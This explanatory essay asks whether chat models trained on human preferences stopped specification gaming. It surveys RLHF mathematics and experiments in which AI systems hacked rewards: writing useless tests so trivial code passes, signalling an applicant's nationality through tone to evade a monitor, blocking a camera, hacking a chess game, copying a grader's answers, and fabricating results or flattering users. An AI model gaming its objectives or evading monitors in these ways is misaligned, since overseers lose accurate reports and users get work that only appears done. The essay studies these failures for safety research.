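# Did chat models trained on human preferences stop gaming their objectives?

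## What specification gaming is and how chat models were trained on preferences

Specification gaming, also commonly called reward hacking, is behaviour by an AI system that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give this definition in *Specification gaming*, and had by then collected around 60 examples. The objective may be a rule that somebody wrote down, such as the points in a game, or a score that a neural network has learned to give. For chat models, it was mostly a learned score.

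A standard example of specification gaming is a boat race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, trained on a video game called CoastRunners. Most people understand the goal as finishing the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to when they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. The learning algorithm worked as it should, but the score was a poor measure of the intended goal.

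The boat race is a classic exploit, meaning gaming that acts on the environment or the scoring program. Other examples are a simulated robot that hooks its legs together and slides along the ground when its task is to walk, and a coding model that writes a special case for each test instead of solving the general problem.

OpenAI's post also listed possible remedies. One was human feedback, and a very small amount of it might have been enough to stop the circling. From 2022 onwards, developers used human feedback on a very large scale to train chat models.

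### From text predictor to assistant

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Given the input "The president of the united states in 2006 was", an untuned model supplies the name and then continues with jumbled web text, as Lambert shows in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Further training turns the model into an assistant. For the first generation of chat models, the central part of this further training was preference training, which tunes a model on people's comparisons or ratings of its answers. Its main form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

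OpenAI established the training method with InstructGPT in early 2022, and later said it had trained ChatGPT the same way, apart from slight differences in data collection. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors as annotators. For the supervised stage, they assembled about 13,000 prompts with answers the annotators had written, and tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's text predictor of the time, to imitate those answers.

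Next, annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt in another set of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairs in which one answer is preferred to the other, so four answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36.

These pairs are the training data for a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. The link between the numbers and people's choices is a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

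P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each an even chance of winning the comparison. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) averaged over all the pairs.

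Only differences between scores matter here. Adding ten points to every answer would change no prediction, so no particular score means "good". Similarly, Lambert notes that the chosen answer in a pair is often not correct, only better than the other. The judgments are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of annotators whose judgments were not used in training with about 70% accuracy.

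The last stage is reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, with no new human labels. The chat model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model's score is called the proxy reward, and the quality it is meant to measure is called the true reward.

The method worked very well as measured by human preference, which it was designed to improve. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3's.

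### What the optimization does to the answers

Developers do not simply let the model chase the reward model's score. The usual objective has a second term that holds the model back:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π₀ the model it started from. The first term is the average score of π's answers. The KL divergence measures how far those answers have moved from the starting model's. It is the average, over answers from π, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), so it is zero when the two models behave alike and grows as π produces more answers that π₀ rarely gave. The weight τ (most papers write β) sets how heavily the objective penalizes this difference, so a smaller τ means stronger optimization.

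The penalty has two purposes. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit overoptimization, which means training past the point where a higher proxy reward brings a lower true reward. The reward model is accurate only on answers fairly close to those it learned from, and the penalty keeps the chat model's answers close to them. The penalty would also be useful with a flawless reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without a penalty, the best strategy is to put all probability on the single highest-scoring answer. The model would then lose its variety, however good that answer was.

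With the penalty, the problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

π* multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/τ), then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all answers to the prompt, so that the probabilities add up to one. This is the optimum because the objective for each prompt can be rewritten as τ · log Z(x) − τ · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise.

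A made-up example with three possible answers to one prompt shows the effect.

| Answer | Score r | Starting probability | After training, τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 70% | 41% | 10% | 0.04% |
| B | 1 | 29% | 47% | 31% | 1% |
| C | 3 | 1% | 12% | 59% | 99% |

This arithmetic is the same whether C really is the best answer or the reward model overrates it, so training can turn a rare mistake into the usual answer just as it can a rare good answer.

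The formula also shows why this kind of training reweights answers that the model could already give, because it multiplies each answer's starting probability and a probability of zero stays at zero. Language models give almost every string of text some tiny probability, so training can still raise very unlikely answers, but they need a much higher score. An answer that starts out a trillion times less likely than its rival must score about 28τ higher to become equally likely. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the same formula to explain where bad habits come from. A behaviour spreads when it is over-represented among the starting model's high-scoring answers. They argue that optimization amplifies this bias, but that the bias itself must come from the learned reward. All this describes an ideal end point, which real training algorithms only approximate.

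Some preference training does not use a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) keeps the same objective but rearranges its solution to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities, as τ · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula compares two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and developers can tune the chat model directly on the comparisons. Training still pushes the model towards whatever the annotators favoured, including their mistakes.

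A reward model is also useful without further training. In best-of-n sampling, the chat model writes n answers to a prompt and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. This also reweights the starting model's answers. If no answers tie, Shapira and colleagues' analysis implies that each answer's starting probability is multiplied by n · U^(n−1), where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. For n = 16, the factor is close to 16 for the highest-scoring answers and about 0.0005 for an answer with the median score. A larger n therefore acts like a smaller τ, except that no answer can become more than n times as likely as it was. Researchers can measure the KL divergence for both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, which is why experiments on overoptimization plot reward against it.

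### What separates this from the boat race

An episode in the boat race lasted many steps, and the boat could collect reward again on every lap of the lagoon. In InstructGPT's training, an episode is one prompt and one answer. The episode ends when the answer is rewarded, and the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model wrote. This is a short-horizon reward, meaning that an answer earns nothing for its later effects, so the model can't set up future rewards or collect the same one repeatedly. The distinction is slightly less clear-cut in conversations with several turns, although annotators normally judge only the last answer.

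Chat models are also scored differently. A fixed program counted the boat's targets, whereas a chat model's score comes from a person or, during most of the training, from a network that imitates human judgments. Unlike a target counter, a person can notice that an answer misses the point of the question. But people can also be wrong about what they see. Krakovna and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand, trained with human feedback, that learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The reward model adds its own errors because it has to extrapolate to answers unlike any that the annotators compared.

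Finally, the boat could act in an environment, whereas a model in ordinary preference training only produces text. It has no files to edit or tests to rewrite, and it can't reach the scoring program. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts known cases in a way that fits this. It places test rewriting and reward tampering in settings such as coding agents and tool use. It places padding and sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment, in preference tuning. So there are at least two possible explanations for why classic exploits are rare in chat models, good judges and a lack of anything to exploit, and the standard set-up had both.

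It also matters who judges the answers. Annotator feedback comes from people a company hires to compare answers, usually under written instructions. User feedback comes from the people the model was answering. It includes thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, choices between two versions, and less direct signals that Lambert's *Over Optimization* calls implicit feedback, such as asking for a new answer or closing the tab. Some companies train on these signals, while others use them only to compare models.

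Annotators' and users' preferences are both imperfect measures of quality. Ouyang and colleagues concede that their annotators had not written most of the prompts and could misread what a user wanted. They also told annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user in the comparisons used for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". Users know what they meant by a question, but they follow no instructions, and nobody pays them to check whether a pleasing answer is true.

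Training on human preferences dominated from about 2022, the year of InstructGPT and ChatGPT, to late 2024. Then OpenAI's o1 and, in early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 made outcome-based reinforcement learning central. This method rewards checkable results, such as a correct sum or a program that passes its tests. Classic exploits also came back into the news. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes many publicized cases since late 2024 and reports that reasoning training raised the rate of gaming in its own tests. This could be a relapse after a few years in which human judgment had kept gaming down, or gaming may never have stopped.

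## The two answers and where they part

The rarity of classic exploits in chat models between 2022 and late 2024 has two main explanations. The relocation view is that gaming never stopped, but models exploited the evaluator instead of the environment, by giving padded, agreeable or persuasive answers. The suppression view is that human judgment of single answers stopped the classic exploits, and that the remaining faults were milder and different in kind. Supporters of both views can point to experiments from before the first chat models, when researchers began to replace written scoring rules with human judgments.

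### Early cases, 2017 to 2020

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on video games and simulated robots without showing them any score. People chose the better of two clips of an agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and a reward model learned from their choices. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour.

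The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object comes from the same project. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the work, reports that the researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

Christiano and colleagues also reported a failure that involved no human error. In some runs on the video game Pong, a program that knew the real score made all the comparisons at the start of training, in place of people. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events, much like the boat's endless laps. The comparisons were correct, but the reward model had learned only from early play and captured just part of the real reward. Collecting new comparisons throughout training prevented this kind of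 exploitation.

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They tuned a version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Labelers picked the best of four summaries at a time, and the main models learned from 60,000 such choices. The researchers call the resulting models "smart copiers". The models copied whole sentences from the source, but varied which ones and usually skipped openings such as greetings.

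| Result for the main model | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| How often it copied whole sentences | 71% | 98% |
| Wins against summaries written by people | 96% | 84% |
| Wins against the first three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |
| Accurate summaries, out of 30 that the researchers checked | 26 | 29 |

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is an easy way to be accurate, and they had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. A model that had learned by imitating human-written summaries was accurate in only 8 of 30 cases on Reddit posts and 19 of 30 on news. But this doesn't explain why labelers so strongly preferred copied text to summaries written by people. The second is that checking for copied sentences is very easy, so labelers who mainly did that could work quickly. The researchers failed to catch this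 during training, and they concede that the labelers were not judging the kind of quality the model was supposed to learn. Copying was probably part real improvement and part shortcut, and we can't separate the two from the labelers' choices alone.

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, got much better results. People preferred their models' summaries to human-written ones and to those of much larger models trained only by imitation. They also tested the effects of over-optimization by training versions with progressively weaker KL penalties. As the penalty weakened, the reward model's score kept rising, but people liked the summaries more only at first, then less. Some of the most heavily optimized summaries contained tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp", which apparently earned high scores from the reward model.

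There are two different errors in these cases. Let r be the reward model's score for an answer, h the average human judgment and q the true quality, all on the same scale. Then:

r − q = (r − h) + (h − q)

The first bracket is the reward model's error in predicting human judgment. It accounts for "pls halp", and the same kind of error caused the endless rallies, where the judge was a program instead of a person. Developers can reduce this error by collecting more comparisons, especially new ones during training. The second bracket is people's own error in judging quality. It accounts for the false grasp and probably for some of the copying. More comparisons by the same judges under the same conditions will not remove it.

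### The case that gaming moved to the evaluator

A judge also specifies what a model is trained to do. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, including behaviour that scores well by mistake, whether the score comes from a target counter, a neural network or a person.

Wang and colleagues at Fudan University give a very general version of this argument in their April 2026 survey. People want many things from an answer, such as truthfulness, safety and the right tone, but a reward model outputs a single number, so answers that differ in important ways will sometimes get the same score. Their example is a valid proof and a fabricated one that a flawed evaluator can't tell apart. If the fabricated proof is easier to produce, optimization will favour it. Obvious features such as length strongly influence the score, while conciseness is harder for a reward model to represent.

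They sort reward hacking into four levels according to what it exploits. The lowest, the feature level, includes verbosity and sycophancy, and they consider it the most common. The higher levels are, in order, fabricated reasoning, manipulation of the judge, and tampering with the environment, such as rewriting tests. They attribute all four to the same cause and expect models to move up the levels as they become more capable. If they are right, a padded chat answer is an early form of the same problem as a rewritten test. The argument gives good reason to expect errors that optimization can find, but it doesn't establish how large those errors are or how far ordinary training exploits them.

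*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a 2024 dialogue between two fictional characters, applies the same idea to human raters. Doomimir, the pessimist, thinks training selects partly for "figuring out what outputs cause humans to press the thumbs-up button". He says raters will make mistakes, and training will reinforce whatever behavior benefits from those mistakes.

An obvious objection is that chat models did not start threatening or bribing their raters, although GPT-4 could explain how bribery works. In the discussion that followed the dialogue, the pessimist replied that threats and bribes are poor ways to get high ratings, because labelers know that the model can neither hurt nor pay anyone. The tricks that work are harder to see. Training can teach a model to invent detailed citations, because these sound good to raters who have no time to check them. Raters will also approve a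 falsehood that they believe themselves, even if the model was trained on many expert papers that contradict it, and the developers may not know better either. On this argument, a lack of visible gaming is weak evidence that gaming had stopped, because an answer that successfully games a judge looks good to that judge.

### The case that the exploits were suppressed

The suppression view starts from the fact that many classic exploits look absurd to people. For example, a person who watched the CoastRunners boat circle a lagoon in flames would not have judged that it was racing well.

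People's mistakes don't necessarily form a strategy that a model can learn. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind gives the example of an agent that books a restaurant table while a person approves each step. The person may carelessly approve a click on the "Menu" link. The agent should then go back, and the person, who can see what has happened so far, is unlikely to immediately repeat the mistake. Shah thinks the result could plausibly be a somewhat inefficient agent that sometimes clicks the wrong link, but he doesn't expect a useless one.

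Simplicia, the optimist in the dialogue, makes a statistical version of this argument. Neural networks can learn to recognize handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, so biased ratings might make a model only slightly worse. But this result holds only if the correct label is more common than any single wrong one. In the summarization experiment, labelers chose the copied text over human summaries in up to 96% of comparisons. If that was a mistake, most of the labelers shared it, and more data from them would only have reinforced it.

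The second part of the case is the short-horizon reward. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose rewarding agents with an overseer's approval of each step, an approach they consider quite similar to RLHF. They expect gaming within one step to be relatively benign and often merely useless, because a single answer offers fewer ways to undermine the evaluation than a long plan does and has less effect on the world. They don't claim to prevent such gaming, because training still favours whatever looks best to the judge at that moment.

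Shah is the senior author of that paper. In early 2025 a reader asked why companies weren't already using the method if it worked. One reason Shah gave was that "there isn't much serious reward hacking going on at all", so developers probably didn't need it yet. This is a well-placed researcher's impression and isn't based on a systematic count, and it depends heavily on what counts as "serious".

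The third part is the KL penalty. In the discussion after the dialogue, the optimist accepts that preference training will produce some sycophancy, since it moves a model towards what raters want to hear. She finds this "a significantly less terrifying failure mode" than threats or bribes, which would require a large KL divergence from the starting model. Ziegler and colleagues give some support to the idea that the penalty keeps text ordinary. In their style experiments, people judged only style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

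However, how much the penalty protects depends on τ. In the exact solution for KL-penalized training, an answer that starts out a million times less likely than an ordinary one becomes equally likely if it scores about 14τ higher. For Reddit posts, Ziegler and colleagues set τ to 0.03 and scaled the reward so that scores for the starting model's answers had a standard deviation of 1. The rare answer would therefore have needed to score only about 0.4 standard deviations higher. At full optimization, the penalty alone would not have prevented bribery if bribes had scored moderately well.

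The suppression view is more convincing as an argument about labelers and limited search, which probably mattered more than the penalty. Labelers would presumably have rejected a clumsy bribe, and the algorithm can only reinforce answers that come up during training. The researchers trained on two million answers, so an answer with a probability of one in a million would have come up about twice if training hadn't changed its probability.

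### Does sycophancy count as specification gaming?

Some of the disagreement is only about words. Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming covers a flattering answer that earns a high score when the developers wanted an accurate one. Wang and colleagues use "reward hacking" just as broadly, and count specification gaming among its synonyms or closely related terms. But Simplicia contrasts "mere" sycophancy with reward hacking that would lead to threats, and Shah's remark is only about serious cases. Two people could therefore agree about every answer the models gave and still disagree about whether reward hacking was common or rare.

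Wang and colleagues cite a stricter, formal definition, under which reward hacking occurs only if optimizing the proxy lowers the expected true reward. Padding would then count only if training had made the answers worse overall. Annotators strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. If they judged correctly, InstructGPT's training would not count as reward hacking, even if some of its answers were too long.

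The boundary between the environment and the evaluator isn't always clear. Wang and colleagues place both camera-angle tricks and test rewriting at the environment level. In the camera-angle example, a simulated hand did act on its environment, but it earned its reward because people misjudged what they saw.

Under the broad definition, sycophancy is specification gaming whenever it raises the score in a way the designers didn't want, but this classification doesn't indicate how dangerous it is. Whether a model that learns to pad its answers is more likely to learn to tamper with tests is an empirical question that needs its own evidence, even though putting both behaviors in one category can suggest that it is.

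### The disputes of fact

Even with an agreed vocabulary, five factual questions would remain. The table shows what one would expect to find on each view.

| Question | If gaming moved to the evaluator | If the exploits were suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Why were the classic exploits absent? | Chat models had nothing to exploit. The exploits should appear once models have files, tools and tests, even if people still judge the results. | People rejected them and short-horizon rewards removed the payoff. They should stay rare wherever people judge single steps, even if models have tools. |
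| Did optimization degrade answers? | Quality falls while the score rises, at levels of optimization that developers actually use. | Quality falls only at much stronger levels, or with poor reward models. |
| Were the gains quality or length? | Much of the gain disappears in comparisons of equally long answers. | Most of the gain remains. |
| Is agreement an exploit or a learned preference? | Raters approve agreeable answers that they would reject if they knew the facts. | Raters stand by their choices, and training has reproduced what they wanted. |
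| Do models learn to mislead? | Raters approve wrong answers more often after training. | Raters catch wrong answers at least as often as before. |

Ordinary human ratings can't settle most of these questions, because they measure h and much of the dispute is about q. The 2020 summarization experiment compared the reward model's scores with the opinions of human raters. It could therefore detect "pls halp", but it would have missed any summary that fooled the raters as well. To find such cases, researchers need a standard better than the training labels. They can use questions with known answers, or experts with more time than the annotators had. They can also have a weak model supply the training labels, so that people can check its mistakes.

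The question about agreement is partly about what raters would think on reflection. If a rater prefers a flattering answer but changes their mind after learning that it contains an error, training on the original choice rewarded a mistake. If the rater still prefers the flattering answer, the model has learned the rater's real preference, and any fault lies in the instructions or the choice of raters. Both cases can apply to the same behaviour, as they probably did to copying.

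The evidence may favour different views on different questions. For example, length might explain much of the measured improvement even if raters are hard to mislead about facts. Whether raters can be misled is especially important for the suppression view, which relies on people to recognize bad behaviour. If training makes wrong answers harder to spot, raters become less reliable as optimization continues, and their success against crude exploits is little reassurance that they will catch subtler ones.

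Both views can explain why the classic exploits have been back in the news since late 2024. Outcome-based reinforcement learning replaced human judges with automatic checks. Around the same time, developers gave models more tools and files, and began to reward the results of long sequences of steps. Supporters of the relocation view can point to the new opportunities for exploits, while supporters of the suppression view can point to the absence of human judges and the longer sequences of steps. Telling the explanations apart requires cases in which only one of these conditions changed.

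## Were the classic exploits trained out or only out of reach?

Three things could explain why the chat models of 2022 to 2024 showed so few classic exploits. Training may have discouraged exploits, because people rejected them or because a short-horizon reward left nothing to gain from them. The models may have lacked opportunity, since a model that only writes text has no scoring program to tamper with. Or they may have lacked the ability to find an exploit and carry it out.

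All three explanations could be partly true, but they predict different behaviour from a chat model that is given files, tools and a flawed test. If training taught the model a general reluctance to cheat, it should do the work honestly or report that it can't. If it had only lacked the opportunity, it should start exploiting the test. If it lacked the ability, it should miss the exploit or fail to carry it out, and more capable models should exploit more, whatever their training.

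A chat model without tools can't edit a test file, so annotators never get the chance to mark it down for doing so. If chat models still avoid such edits when they do get tools, they must have learned to avoid cheating more generally, perhaps from low ratings for dishonest answers or from their pretraining text.

### What a short horizon prevents

The best experimental evidence on discouraging exploits comes from MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). Farquhar and colleagues trained agents on the same tasks with the same feedback, and changed only how far ahead the training optimized for reward.

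In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation s₀ learns to choose the action a₀ that maximizes its expected reward over the whole episode:

r(s₀, a₀) + E[γ · r(s₁, a₁) + γ² · r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The sum runs to the end of the episode, and γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops all the later rewards and adds an approval term, A:

r(s₀, a₀) + A(s₀, a₀)

A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing its results. The agent can therefore still learn to take steps that only help later, if the overseer expects them to.

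In one of the two language-model settings, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, wrote programs and also the tests for them. An episode had two steps:

1. The model reads a programming problem and writes ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. This score has a tenth of the weight of the program's score.
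2. The model reads the problem and its own tests, then writes a program. Its reward is the share of the tests that the program passes, minus a penalty for length, which typically came to between 0.2 and 1 point.

The loophole is that tests can be correct and still be useless. Suppose the problem is to decide whether a triangle is isosceles. If all ten tests use isosceles triangles, a very short program that always answers "True" passes every one. Some made-up numbers within the paper's scoring rules show how the two kinds of training treat this, with γ = 1:

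| Tests the model writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Ordinary total | What MONA counts when the model writes tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.1 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| All with the same answer | 0.1 | 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training reinforces writing useless tests because they make the next step easier. MONA removes this incentive because the program's reward never counts toward the choice of tests.

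The experiment came out the same way. Across ten runs with each method, models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote simple tests and got a high measured reward, but their programs did badly on tests the models never saw. Models trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. Models tried the trick during training under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

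Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for training to improve it by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They believe this unusual prompt affected what the model tried. The result is therefore good evidence about what the two kinds of training reinforce, but weaker evidence about how readily a normally prompted model would find the trick.

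The other language-model setting was a simulated loan decision. The model first rewrote an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalized any hint of it. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that the rewarded decision matched the applicant's finances 70% of the time and their nationality every time. A right decision earned one point and a wrong one lost one point, so a model that used only the finances could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

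MONA reached roughly that ceiling. Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. The ordinarily trained model had learned to signal the applicant's nationality through its tone, describing identical finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, its performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change.

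The last setting, Camera Dropbox, had no language model. An agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera would register it and end the episode. The agent could score twice by first pushing a box in front of the camera and then putting both boxes in the hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent did the intended task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives figures for a neural-network version, based on data the MONA team released. The agent gamed the task in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none after MONA. These figures confirm the published contrast but do not come from an independent rerun of the training.

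These results support the suppression view's claim about the horizon. Models in ordinary training got the same feedback on each step as models trained with MONA but still learned to game their objectives, so judging each step doesn't prevent gaming if training also rewards a step for what it makes possible later. Preference training on single answers has no later steps to reward. But the judges in these experiments were programs and language models, so the results can't show whether people would have rejected the exploits.

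### What it leaves open

MONA doesn't prevent gaming within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence its current reward, including the overseer's approval. In the programming setting, the model could still write a program that recognizes each test input and returns the stored answer. This needs no preparation in an earlier step, so it can earn the full reward in one step. The same is true of an answer that persuades a rater of something false. The researchers argue only that gaming within one step is usually easier to notice, and that developers should keep the steps small enough to judge.

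The horizon argument has a serious gap when applied to chat models. Hard-coding answers to tests is a classic exploit, and it fits easily into a single response. A short horizon can explain why chat models didn't learn to prepare exploits in advance, but not why they rarely hard-coded answers. Either the raters noticed when they did, or test results usually didn't affect the reward.

A short horizon also doesn't help if the approval depends on what happens next. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval for the rewritten text. Although training still optimized only one step ahead, the model soon learned to signal nationality through its tone again, because the fixed copy responded to it. The protection therefore relies on rewarding what the overseer expects to be useful, regardless of what happens afterward.

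Heath tried a learned form of approval in Camera Dropbox. Two simple classifiers learned from recorded behaviour, one to predict whether a move would lead to the intended result and the other to predict whether it would lead to the exploit. The approval was the difference between their predictions. In the best run, the agent never gamed the task, but it achieved the intended result only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the original exact approval.

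This is little evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, and points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. One of the classifiers had also learned specifically to recognize the exploit, whereas MONA is meant to prevent gaming that an overseer can't recognize. Early chat models' clean records are similarly hard to interpret, because a model that can't use tools properly will also have one.

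### Chat models with something to exploit

By 2024, chat models were good enough at using tools for researchers to test them directly. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told models to win against a powerful chess program and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 often hacked the game without further prompting. The chat models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only when the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

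None of the three explanations fits this perfectly. The chat models could carry out the exploit, so they didn't lack the ability. Opportunity alone didn't make them cheat, but one discouraging sentence about normal play did, so any reluctance they had learned was shallow. They differed most clearly from the reasoning models in that they didn't look for an exploit on their own. This evidence comes from only one game, which the models had almost no chance of winning honestly.

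*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) covers the more ordinary case where an honest solution exists. Thirteen models used a command line to process data, search logs, speed up programs and reconstruct damaged records, and were not told they were being evaluated. In one task, the model had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. An honest solution took about eight tool calls. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 instead found a folder with the grader's precomputed answers and copied them in two calls.

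The harder versions of the tasks had the same loopholes but took more work to solve honestly, typically 23 tool calls instead of 12.

| Model | Kind | Tasks solved | Exploit rate | Exploit rate on harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chat | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chat | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Chat | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek R1-Zero | Reasoning | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
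| o1 | Reasoning | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Later model, mixed training | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

This is the best evidence that chat models had learned some restraint. They had the opportunity to use exploits, and they could do the tasks, since V3 solved nearly as many as R1-Zero. But they used an exploit in fewer than 1% of cases. Those few exploits were mostly passive, such as reading leaked answers. R1-Zero and o3 more often fabricated intermediate results to skip required steps, or tampered with the evaluation.

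The chat models' exploit rates rose to around 4% on the harder versions, which made honest work more laborious but left the loopholes unchanged. This rise would not have shown up in the 2022–2024 record, which came mostly from questions that a model could answer in one go.

Thaman attributes the difference between the models to reinforcement learning, but calls the DeepSeek comparison observational. V3 and R1-Zero share a base model, the text predictor from the first stage of training, but all their later training differed. R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning on checkable results, with no human examples or preferences. Its higher rate could mean that outcome-based rewards taught it to exploit, or that it missed training that taught V3 not to. Testing the base model alone could help distinguish these explanations, but an untuned text predictor would probably fail most of the tasks.

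The figures also warrant some caution, because with a few hundred observations per model, a rate of 0.6% corresponds to one or two incidents. Thaman also reports non-zero rates as low as 0.3% for single groups of tasks, although one incident in such a group should have produced a rate above 1%. The gap between 0.6% and 13.9% is far too large for rounding to explain, but the differences between the chat models are too small to be meaningful.

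Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had an exploit rate of zero on the standard tasks, which suggests that outcome-based training doesn't inevitably bring back the exploits. Thaman describes both models as products of a broader pipeline in which reinforcement learning is only one part. Developers can apparently train a model to avoid most exploits even when it has tools. That makes it more plausible that earlier preference training had a similar effect, but it doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

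### Before and after reasoning training

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of models in eight settings. Each pair had an earlier model and a partner that had gone through reasoning training. Their "data entry" setting is a coding task with a classic exploit. The model has to summarize three articles from separate files, but one file is empty. It can read the scoring program, which checks only that there are three summaries of 200 to 500 characters. The model games the task if it invents the missing summary and says nothing about the empty file.

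In the "customer service" setting, the model helps simulated customers of a software company, some friendly and some abusive. It is instructed to end every conversation with a link where the customer can rate it. Gaming is measured by how much more often the model leaves out the link for abusive customers, who would probably rate it badly. This also exploits the evaluator, but the model does it by influencing who gives ratings, without needing to write a more pleasing answer.

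Reasoning training raised the overall rate of gaming in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings, to about four times as high, and by 43% in the others.

The earlier models' overall rates can't have been zero, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The reported increases imply that the earlier models gamed between 37% and 76% as often as their later counterparts. DeepSeek V3 gamed about 64% as often as R1, which looks very different from Thaman's results, where R1-Zero's rate was 23 times V3's.

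One reason is that R1 and R1-Zero are different models, but the tasks probably matter more. In several of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings, the model can't fully succeed honestly, or it learns from the prompt what will score highly. One coding task includes a test with a wrong expected output, so only an incorrect program can pass every test. In a multiple-choice task, the model learns from the prompt that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer. As in the chess experiment, chat models game their objectives much less when they have to find the exploit themselves than when the task points to it.

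The earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings, such as data entry, to cheat at all, so part of the large increase on coding tasks may reflect better ability. Ability can hardly explain the increases in settings where gaming takes no skill, such as picking the high-scoring option in a multiple-choice question. The smaller average increase outside coding may be closer to how much the models' inclination to game changed, although the reasoning training also included a lot of coding.

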